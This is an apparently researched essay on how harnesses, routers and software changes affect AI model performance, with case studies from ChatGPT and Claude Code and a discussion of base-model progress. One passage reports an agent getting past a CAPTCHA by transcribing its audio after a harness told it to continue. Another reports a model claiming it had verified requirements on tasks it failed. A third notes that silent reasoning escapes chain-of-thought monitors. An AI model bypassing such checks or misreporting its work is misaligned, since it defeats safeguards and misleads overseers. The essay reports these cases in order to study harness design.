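A harness may include instructions for the model to run the tests after every edit and fix whatever fails. A developer can train the model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with the same tools but without these instructions. Attempts in which the model happens to run the tests and fix the failures succeed more often, so training reinforces the tool calls that ran the tests. Eventually the model runs the tests without being told to, and the instructions become redundant.

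Guo and colleagues call this internalization and say developers now train models this way to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues examined 192 errors in runs on Terminal-Bench 4 and found signs of internalization. In 180 cases, the model began responding to the error without a prompt from the harness.

The same training can make a model dependent on one harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment called Polar, in which one model was trained with reinforcement learning in several harnesses. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness made for it, probably because it had already learned to work in Qwen Code.

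A strong model may therefore need fewer instructions but still depend on getting its input in a familiar form. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that discarded reasoning OpenAI had trained it to reuse. A similar mismatch might explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did so badly in Codex, but *PolyWorkBench* did not test this.

### Training a model to imitate its own harness

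A developer can also record a model working inside a harness and train the model to reproduce the whole process without the harness. Gai and colleagues, who proved that some computations cannot be done in a short single pass, tried this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights.

The harness arranges model calls in a tree. In the largest tree, 64 calls each attempt the problem separately. Another 16 calls each read four of these attempts and write a new solution, four more calls do the same with the 16 solutions, and a final call writes the answer. This 85-call tree's accuracy was 43.6 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent for a single call.

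Gai and colleagues joined the text of each successful run into one transcript and trained the same model to write such transcripts in a single pass. Its accuracy levelled off near 36 per cent, so it kept about two fifths of the harness's gain. Letting the training adjust more of the weights made little difference. When they trained a larger version of the model, with 4 billion weights, it became more accurate than the harness. The larger version was probably better at these problems before this training, so the result doesn't prove that it learned the harness's method.

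Experiments with much smaller models allow a cleaner comparison. Gai and colleagues trained networks of about 680,000 weights on bracket-matching problems and box-pushing puzzles, then put them in harnesses that could undo mistakes or search for a route. Networks of the same size, trained on records of these runs, stayed below the harness's accuracy however much data or training they received. Larger networks matched the harness's accuracy and eventually exceeded it.

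A network of the original size could learn to do what a simpler harness does, which is only to delete a fixed number of tokens after a mistake and rewrite them. The network matched that harness on problems like those in its training data, but not fully on unfamiliar ones.

In another experiment, longer reasoning also closed the gap between small models working alone and the same models in a harness that checked every step. The models had to simplify arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. Those trained to write out only the first few steps did far worse without the harness, but those trained to write out 19 or 20 steps did equally well with or without it.

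A heavily trained model may gain little from a simple harness. QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion weights, was trained with reinforcement learning on olympiad proofs. Arranging up to seven calls to it in a tree gave no detectable gain. A tree of 40 calls did help, but its transcripts would have been more than five times as long as the context window Gai and colleagues considered for training. So a procedure can be too long for a model to imitate in one pass, even if the model can carry out each step.

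### What has to stay outside the weights

Training can teach a model to plan, retry, and guard against some failures. The harness Pi sets no time limit on commands by default. On one task in Pi, Kimi K3 started an image editor that waited for further input until the 40-minute deadline. Kimi K3 made the same mistake in another harness, openJiuwen, which stopped the command after five minutes and returned an error. The model then identified the cause and finished the task. GPT-6 Astra has learned to avoid the problem by setting its own time limit on more than half of its commands in Pi. A default limit in the harness would protect every model without any training.

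Fresh information, such as today's share price, still has to come from outside, though training can teach a model when to search for it.

Programs also have to run outside the model. A strong model can often predict what a program will print, but predicting that a test will pass doesn't establish that it does, and describing a file doesn't save it to disk. Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 in the openJiuwen harness, and at the end of 35 of them it reported that it had verified every requirement. The harness usually asked for one more check before the end, but this never decided the outcome in the runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues compared closely. On one task, the model repeated its flawed test and again reported a perfect result. The researchers suggest training models to choose better tests, since a reminder to check again gives the model no new evidence.

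Software outside the model also needs to enforce permissions. Training can make a model less likely to delete files or send a message without approval, but only the surrounding software can guarantee that it won't. That software also has to handle the model's requests for help properly. In one of Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a check meant to block automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there, and the model scored zero. Another, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue, so the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, and got full marks for the task. Li, Zhou and colleagues recommend giving models an explicit way to report that a step needs a person, and having the harness respect it.

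## Deployed products that changed while the model stayed the same

Companies often change the software around a model in a deployed product, which can make the answers better or worse while the weights stay the same. Such a change is a natural experiment because it allows a before-and-after comparison, even though it wasn't made to study its effects. ChatGPT and Claude Code both have detailed public records of these changes. Many of the changes to ChatGPT involve its router.

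### Trying a cheap model first

The main reason for routing is that models differ greatly in price. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared twelve models from five companies. Ten million tokens of input cost $30 with GPT-4 and $0.20 with the small model GPT-J. The paper proposed a cascade, in which the software sends a question to a cheap model first and to a more expensive one only if the first answer looks doubtful.

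To find doubtful answers, a small network scores each answer's reliability from 0 to 1, based on the question and the answer. If the score is above a set threshold, the user gets that answer. Chen and colleagues trained the network on questions with known answers and used the same questions to choose the models and thresholds.

In one test, the task was to tell from financial headlines which way the price of gold was moving. The cascade accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to AI21's J1-Large and accepted any answer that scored above 0.37. The remaining headlines went to GPT-4. This cost 80 per cent less than sending every headline to GPT-4 and was 1.5 per cent more accurate. The cascade could beat GPT-4 because on about 6 per cent of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right. The test suited the method because there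 were only four possible answers and the training headlines came from the same collection as the test headlines.

How much a company saves depends on which requests it sends to the expensive model. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 per request and answers 80 per cent of requests correctly, while an expensive model costs 10 per request and answers 95 per cent correctly, including every request the cheap model gets right. Out of 100 requests, both models get 80 right, only the expensive model gets another 15 right, and both get 5 wrong.

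If the software sends 30 per cent of requests to the strong model, the average cost is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.7. Choosing those requests at random gives accuracy of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 95, or 84.5 per cent. A perfect choice includes the 15 per cent of requests that only the strong model gets right, so accuracy reaches 95 per cent.

| Method | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 1 | 80% |
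| 30% to the strong model, at random | 3.7 | 84.5% |
| 30% to the strong model, chosen perfectly | 3.7 | 95% |
| Only the 15% that need the strong model | 2.35 | 95% |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 3 | 95% |
| Strong model only | 10 | 95% |

The perfect cascade costs 3 instead of 2.35 because it runs the cheap model on every request and also sends the more expensive model the 5 requests that neither can answer. A more realistic check might catch 80 per cent of the wrong answers and also reject 10 per cent of the right ones. The cascade would then send 24 per cent of requests to the more expensive model, at an average cost of 3.4 and with about 92 per cent accuracy.

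Cascades save less on hard tasks because, as *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out, every doubtful answer leads to a full call to the strong model. If the cheap model were right on only 40 per cent of requests, even a perfect check would send the other 60 per cent to the strong model, and the average cost would be 7.

### Choosing a model before it answers

A cascade can make the user wait for two or three models in turn. A router instead chooses one model based only on the question. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response.

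Each pair of models had very few votes, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers. They treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. The routers learned to estimate from the question how likely a strong model's response was to beat a weak model's. One router gives more weight to past votes on similar questions, while another uses a language model with 8 billion parameters. Because votes were scarce, they also had GPT-4 judge about 120,000 pairs of responses, which cost around $700.

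The router sends a question to the strong model if the estimated probability is at or above a threshold. A company can raise this threshold to send more questions to the weak model, which makes the product cheaper to run but less accurate without changing either model.

Ong and colleagues measure a router by how much of the gap between the weak and the strong model it closes. In the example above, the gap is 15 points and the random choice closes 4.5 of them, or 30 per cent. In their illustration, with GPT-4 as the strong model, a router closed half the gap by sending 37 per cent of questions to GPT-4, while a random choice would have needed to send 50 per cent. On some public benchmarks, their routers cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality, and they worked with models that were not in the training data. But the routers learned mainly from votes, and people can vote for a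 pleasant response that contains a mistake.

### How well routers work

Later tests on more models and tasks have been less favourable. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of questions. Thirteen were leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the methods tested on these included FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and the commercial router OpenRouter. Several recent methods, including OpenRouter, did no better than sending every question to the single best model, and they did not reliably cut costs without losing accuracy.

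The other 20 models were small and similar in size, but had different strengths. Some did best on mathematics and others on code, so a router could gain by choosing well. The leading routing methods performed about equally, and close to a simple rule that sends each set of questions to the model with the best score on it. Li and colleagues conclude that routers may mostly be recognising the subject of a question. The routers did poorly on questions that few models got right. On the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the best routers picked a correct model only 23 to 25 per cent of the time. Picking at random would have succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time.

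*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that, in that study, a very simple method could compete with more elaborate ones. It looks up similar past questions and picks a model that did well on them. The best routers score a few points above the best single model, and a router that always picked a correct model when there was one would score about twenty points above the best routers. Some of those twenty points probably come from lucky guesses, as in the Colombian law test.

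If the best routers add only a few points to the best model's accuracy, routing is unlikely to explain much of the improvement in chatbots since 2023. Routing can help a company afford to offer a strong model to millions of people, but it can also suddenly make a product worse.

### ChatGPT's router, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system". Users had previously picked from a list of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess". With GPT-5, a router chose for them among several models, some fast and cheap and others slower and better at reasoning.

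Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that after GPT-5 launched, developers complained of worse performance and many users missed the older models. OpenAI said it had fixed "buggy routing", brought back GPT-4o for paying users and raised usage limits. A router that sends hard questions to a fast model can make good models look poor, so the routing fault may explain some of the complaints. We cannot tell how many, because OpenAI introduced the router and the new models and removed the old ones all at once.

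On 12 August, OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Altman said that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

The router got more people to use reasoning models. Altman said soon after the launch that their use had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. But on 11 December, OpenAI removed automatic switching for the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Users on those plans then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu.

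The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises WIRED's reporting on why OpenAI rolled back its GPT-5 router. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Sending more questions to reasoning models had also increased the company's costs.

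One unnamed source reported the fall in daily users, without giving a figure. The effect on accuracy is also unknown. GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1 on the same day, so comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after 11 December would mix the router's effect with the new model's.

OpenAI moved another part of the router's work into a model. The router had been sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and began sending them to GPT-5 Instant so that users got a quicker reply.

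Changes to reasoning time are better examples of a product changing while its model stayed the same. On 17 September 2025, OpenAI let paying users choose how long GPT-5 Thinking would reason and made "Standard" the default. Plus subscribers had previously had the longer "Extended" setting, so those who kept the default got less reasoning from the same model.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the reasoning time for GPT-5.2 Thinking's Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users "prefer faster responses". It also reduced the time for Extended by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. Until then, people who chose Extended for extra reasoning got less of it than before, although the names of the model and the setting had not changed. The release notes give no test scores from before or after the reductions.

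Usage limits can also change which model answers. From July 2026, users who reached their limit for GPT-5.5 Instant got a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which did not appear in the list of models. Someone using or auditing the chatbot could therefore get answers from both models on the same day.

OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning on its Plus plan and its more expensive Pro plan on 14 September 2026, except for safety purposes. Automatic choice soon returned in Dots, ChatGPT's always-on personal agents, which launched on 29 September with only GPT-6 Astra. On 3 November, Sood (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that Dots would choose between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra for each task, and could use both for different parts of a task. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that Terra was faster and would help the company offer Dots to more people. Waiting may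 be less of a problem with Dots than in a chat, because Dots can work while the user is away.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software. The changes also affected Anthropic's toolkit for building agents and its office-work product, Cowork.

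| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic says the changes did not affect developers who called the same models from their own software through its API. This is strong evidence that the cause was outside the models' weights, though it relies on the company's own account.

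The first change was to effort, a setting that Claude Code sends with each request to control how much the model reasons. Opus 4.6 had been running on high effort by default and sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a clearer control for raising the effort level, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it made high effort the default again. When Opus 4.7 arrived, Anthropic set its default one level above high.

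### Whether users prefer speed to accuracy

OpenAI and Anthropic both reduced reasoning to make their products faster, but Anthropic reversed its decision because users said they preferred better answers. What people use the products for may partly explain the difference. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe will notice a two-minute wait but may never notice a small mistake. A programmer often discovers a mistake when the program fails, and then has to spend time fixing it.

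A gain in accuracy can also be hard to notice. Suppose a router sends an extra 6 per cent of requests to a reasoning model, which is right 20 percentage points more often on those requests. Accuracy over all requests rises by only 1.2 points. Most users would miss that gain but notice the slower replies.

People's use of the settings is weaker evidence of their preferences than it seems. Fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users used reasoning models when they had to select one, and most Claude Code users kept medium effort, but many of them may not have known about the setting or understood what it did. The reported fall in ChatGPT's daily users would be better evidence that people dislike waiting, because the router made them wait whether or not they had changed a setting.

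Less reasoning also saves the company money, so its claim that users prefer speed deserves some caution. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that some users will give up accuracy for speed, especially in casual chat, and that a company measuring success by daily users has a reason to let them.

### The bug that erased earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that in later calls the model has the reasons for its edits as well as the edits. Anthropic's servers also temporarily store, or cache, recently processed input, which makes the next call cheaper and faster. If the user takes a long break, the servers clear the conversation from the cache and must reprocess all of it when the user returns.

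On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce costs by having Claude Code remove old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead removed it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block.

Suppose the model decides in the morning not to edit a file because another program depends on it. After a lunch break, the programmer asks for another change. The model's input still contains the morning's edits, but it may no longer contain the reason for leaving that file alone, so the model may edit it. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive, and said it chose odd tools. If they sent a message while the model was using a tool, the bug could delete even the reasoning from the current task.

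The bug also made Claude Code more expensive to run. Each deletion changed the input, so the cached version no longer matched and the servers had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

GPT-5.6 Sol had lost its earlier reasoning in a similar way on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how much its own bug hurt performance, and the effect could be much smaller on ordinary programming tasks than on those games.

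### The length limit and the 3 per cent drop

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt. The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

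After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure each one's effect. On one test, the length limit was linked to a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. Anthropic does not say what the test measured, how many others it ran, or whether the drop was in percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, although a company that runs enough tests will find a drop of this size somewhere by chance.

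Small losses like this are easy to miss. If a model solves 70 per cent of tasks, two runs on separate samples of 500 tasks will differ by at least 3 percentage points about 30 per cent of the time, even if nothing has changed. Using the same tasks for both runs reduces the noise, but the loss can still go undetected if those tasks do not require the kind of work that the instruction disrupts.

The ablation is better evidence about the length limit than the complaints, because many users switched to Opus 4.7 on the day the limit took effect and so got a new model and a new instruction together. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user found the brevity instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. If so, the date the change ended is also uncertain.

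In all three cases, a software change kept the model from working as well as it could, and Anthropic fixed the problem by undoing the change. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how much Claude Code's software helps when it works properly.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback. Its internal tests did not reproduce the problems.

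The reasoning bug was especially hard to find because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's staff often used different versions of Claude Code from the public one, and an internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had also passed human review, automated review and automated tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

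Users had even less information. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. She found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, after less research, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later identified. But she could not tell from Claude Code records alone whether the software or the model had changed. She would also have needed to run the same tasks through the API.

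Some users also reported that Claude Code passed parts of their work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs, and Anthropic does not discuss it in its account. A programmer who is watching can correct a smaller model's poor result, but an automated process may take several more steps based on that result before anyone notices.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every change to its system prompt on each model, and introduce risky changes gradually. It also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code to see whether a model could have caught the reasoning bug. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

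## How much the underlying models have changed

Anthropic repaired Claude Code in April 2026 without changing the weights of its models. By November, Anthropic had released stronger models for the same product.

People who say that the model under a chatbot "changes little" can mean three things. The first is that the weights stay the same, which is often true for weeks or months, as with Claude Code, but false over years. The second is that a company keeps one base model and only gives it new post-training. The third is that the company trains new base models, but these are hardly better than the old ones. The second and third describe parts of OpenAI's recent history quite well, but neither implies that the models people use have barely improved.

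### Gary Marcus's case for symbolic tools

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits much of the recent improvement to combining neural networks with symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules, rather than to bigger models. For 25 years he has argued for this combination, which he calls neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argued that the makers of those two models had adopted the idea without admitting it. His evidence was that the models got some of their best results by running code.

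xAI's own figures for Grok 4 give him some support. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many subjects, Grok 4 scored 25.4 per cent without tools and 38.6 per cent with them. The weights were the same in both cases, so the tools added about 13 points.

Marcus (2026), in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, makes the bolder claim that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not "because of scaling". He made it after Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines. Marcus singles out print.ts, which he describes as a 3,167-line kernel with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He writes that early AI researchers such as John McCarthy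 would have recognised this kind of rule-following program at once.

The leak shows that Claude Code contains a great deal of ordinary software, but the amount of code is a poor measure of its effect. Some of the 500,000 lines serve features that Anthropic had not released, and others let people control the program from a phone. Code can also be long because it is untidy, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess".

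A much shorter harness does nearly as well on at least one test. mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, according to Guo and colleagues. With Claude Opus 4.5 it solved 76.8 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.9 per cent for the best result Anthropic reported with its own software. METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and a simple loop, although nobody was available to answer the agent's questions during the test.

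Marcus counts any call to a code interpreter as symbolic AI, so by his definition both mini-SWE-agent and OpenAI's 2021 calculator are neurosymbolic. If the weak systems of 2021 and the strong ones of 2026 all have symbolic parts, the presence of those parts can't by itself explain the improvement, which must come from something that changed in between.

Marcus is more careful in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, where he says that the approach is a starting point and no panacea, and that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes. He also describes stronger evidence, a direct comparison from Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the best purely neural robot-control model. On a four-block version that neither had practised,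 the combined system succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the neural models failed completely. The combined system also used far less energy, but Marcus notes that its designers built it for that one purpose.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, takes the opposite view. He is known for "the bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-made element is "probably a mistake". That seems too strong if it covers interpreters and proof checkers, which clearly help. But these are general tools, and the model controls how they are used. A planner that encodes the rules of one puzzle is closer to what Sutton warns against.

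### Newer models in the same harness

If symbolic software explained most of the progress, new models would score only slightly higher than older ones in the same old harness. Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified scores that allow this comparison. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in two harnesses.

| Model | SWE-agent with tools | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0 | – |
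| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2 | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 73.2 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 82.0 |

The share of failed tasks fell from 51.0 to 26.8 per cent in SWE-agent and from 47.2 to 18.0 per cent in mini-SWE-agent. Part of this improvement comes from moving from Sonnet to Opus models, which are larger and more expensive. But among the three Sonnet models alone, the share of tasks solved in SWE-agent rose from 49.0 to 72.4 per cent. Reasoning settings also differ between rows, which affects the comparison slightly.

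OpenAI's models have improved similarly. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 scored 65.0 per cent at a medium reasoning setting and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks, GPT-5 scored 35.2 per cent, GPT-5.2 54.0 and GPT-5.3-Codex 64.7, all in a harness called Terminus 2.

ARC-AGI-3 results extend the comparison to September 2026. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, though that harness understates what both models can do.

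Marcus's argument is stronger for web browsing. WebArena tests whether an agent can carry out tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop or a discussion forum. GPT-4o completed 13.1 per cent of the tasks in a basic set-up and 54.6 per cent in a specialised harness called WebOperator. The much newer Gemini 3 Pro completed fewer, 51.2 per cent, in a plainer harness called BrowserGym.

The model still mattered within BrowserGym, where GPT-4 scored 23.5 per cent, GPT-4o 31.4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 51.2. Gemini 3 Pro reached 71.6 per cent in its own specialised harness. Guo and colleagues warn that the WebArena systems also differ in their prompts, retries and search budgets, so WebOperator's 41-point gain may be partly due to a lot of extra computation.

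### Newer models without tools

Testing a model without tools removes most of the surrounding software's contribution. In early 2025, OpenAI reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam of 3.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 9.1 per cent for o1, its first reasoning model. That August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported 24.8 per cent for GPT-5 without tools. In December, OpenAI published scores with and without tools for its next two models.

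| Model | No tools | Search and Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model gained 8.8 points without tools but only 2.8 with them. Someone who saw only the scores with tools could easily have concluded that OpenAI had barely changed the model. The calculator formula predicts that tools can hide a model's improvement in this way.

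Tools added 17 points to GPT-5.1's score and 11 to GPT-5.2's, both large gains. But the score without tools rose by 31 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, which search engines and interpreters can't explain. Models also got better at multiplying without tools over the same years.

### Which ChatGPT models share a base model

A higher score without tools means the weights got better at the test, but it doesn't show which stage of training improved them. OpenAI rarely says which of its releases share a base model, so most of the evidence comes from people outside the company.

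The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the base model of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Others have compared the models' knowledge of events in successive months, and one of them guessed that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 extend the GPT-4o line with extra training data and that GPT-5.2 has a different base. This evidence is weak because a gap in a model's knowledge may come from its post-training. A shared tokenizer doesn't prove a shared base either, since developers often reuse a tokenizer for several generations.

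"The same base model" is also a loose description if the developer has continued pre-training on newer text, because this changes the base model's weights. The releases then have only an earlier version of the base model in common.

If GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 share a base model, then post-training, perhaps with some extra data, raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools from 3.3 to 25.7 per cent. ChatGPT's model would then have changed a lot, even though OpenAI had kept the same base.

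The period seems to have ended in the spring of 2026. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, known inside the company as Spud. According to Natural 20's *I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch that progress over the last two years had been surprisingly slow. In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), gw recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. The commenter also calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training during those two years.

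### How well the base models predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). These data can be used to test whether successive base models really were so similar. Log-perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text before any post-training, so neither reinforcement learning nor a harness can affect it.

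Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". If that probability is 0.40, the token contributes its negative natural logarithm, −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. The score is the average of these values over every token in the test text, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

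*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the release, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 could solve one long-open mathematical problem after another. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the right token. The differences in probability multiply over a text. If two models use the same tokens, one at 0.76 gives a 100-token passage about three million (e¹⁵) times the probability that one at 0.91 does.

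According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, was an exception and scored close to GPT-5.5. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

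So there is good evidence that successive base models had similar ability during that period, at least at OpenAI. But GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4. GPT-5.2 even scored 19 points higher than GPT-5 in the Terminus 2 harness, though it was hardly better at predicting text.

The claim stopped being true in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores of OpenAI's models. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop of 0.15, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and the model that scored 0.76, would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one at the new rate.

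gw thinks the sudden bend has a mundane explanation. OpenAI fixed its problems with pre-training, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power to scale up with. If so, the steep part of the line is partly a company catching up, and it need not continue at that rate.

The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small set of internal code. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train on more code, so they might improve more on this test than elsewhere. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Such an error could distort the comparison of GPT-4 with later models, but it wouldn't create the bend in 2026.

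A better base model also does not translate directly into better benchmark scores. The trend in OpenAI's log-perplexity changed slope in 2026, but the trends in two broad measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. The explanation comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

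Other companies may have a different history. In December, Kaplan (2026) published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. The two companies' numbers aren't directly comparable, because different tokenizers and test texts give different scores.

### Pre-training and unwritten reasoning

Better pre-training appears to help most visibly when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues studied this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) because people who monitor a model's written reasoning will miss whatever it can work out silently. They found that models were better at unwritten reasoning when their base models predicted text better. Some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, could make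 models better at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the same correlation. The post also cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its input through some of its layers repeatedly. A looped network can do more computation before each token, so it could improve at unwritten reasoning even if its log-perplexity stayed the same.

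OpenAI's base models improved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which may help explain the jump in immediate arithmetic that Baherwani and colleagues found between the two. But post-training also changed, and two models are too few to establish a cause.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far better at problems they could reason through at length, while their base models predicted text about as well as before. A test of instant answers would probably have missed much of that improvement. In 2026, instant answers also started to improve quickly.

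### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws it out

If post-training can improve models this much while their base models barely change, the ability may have been in the base models from the start. Yang Yue and colleagues made a similar argument in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which started a long dispute.

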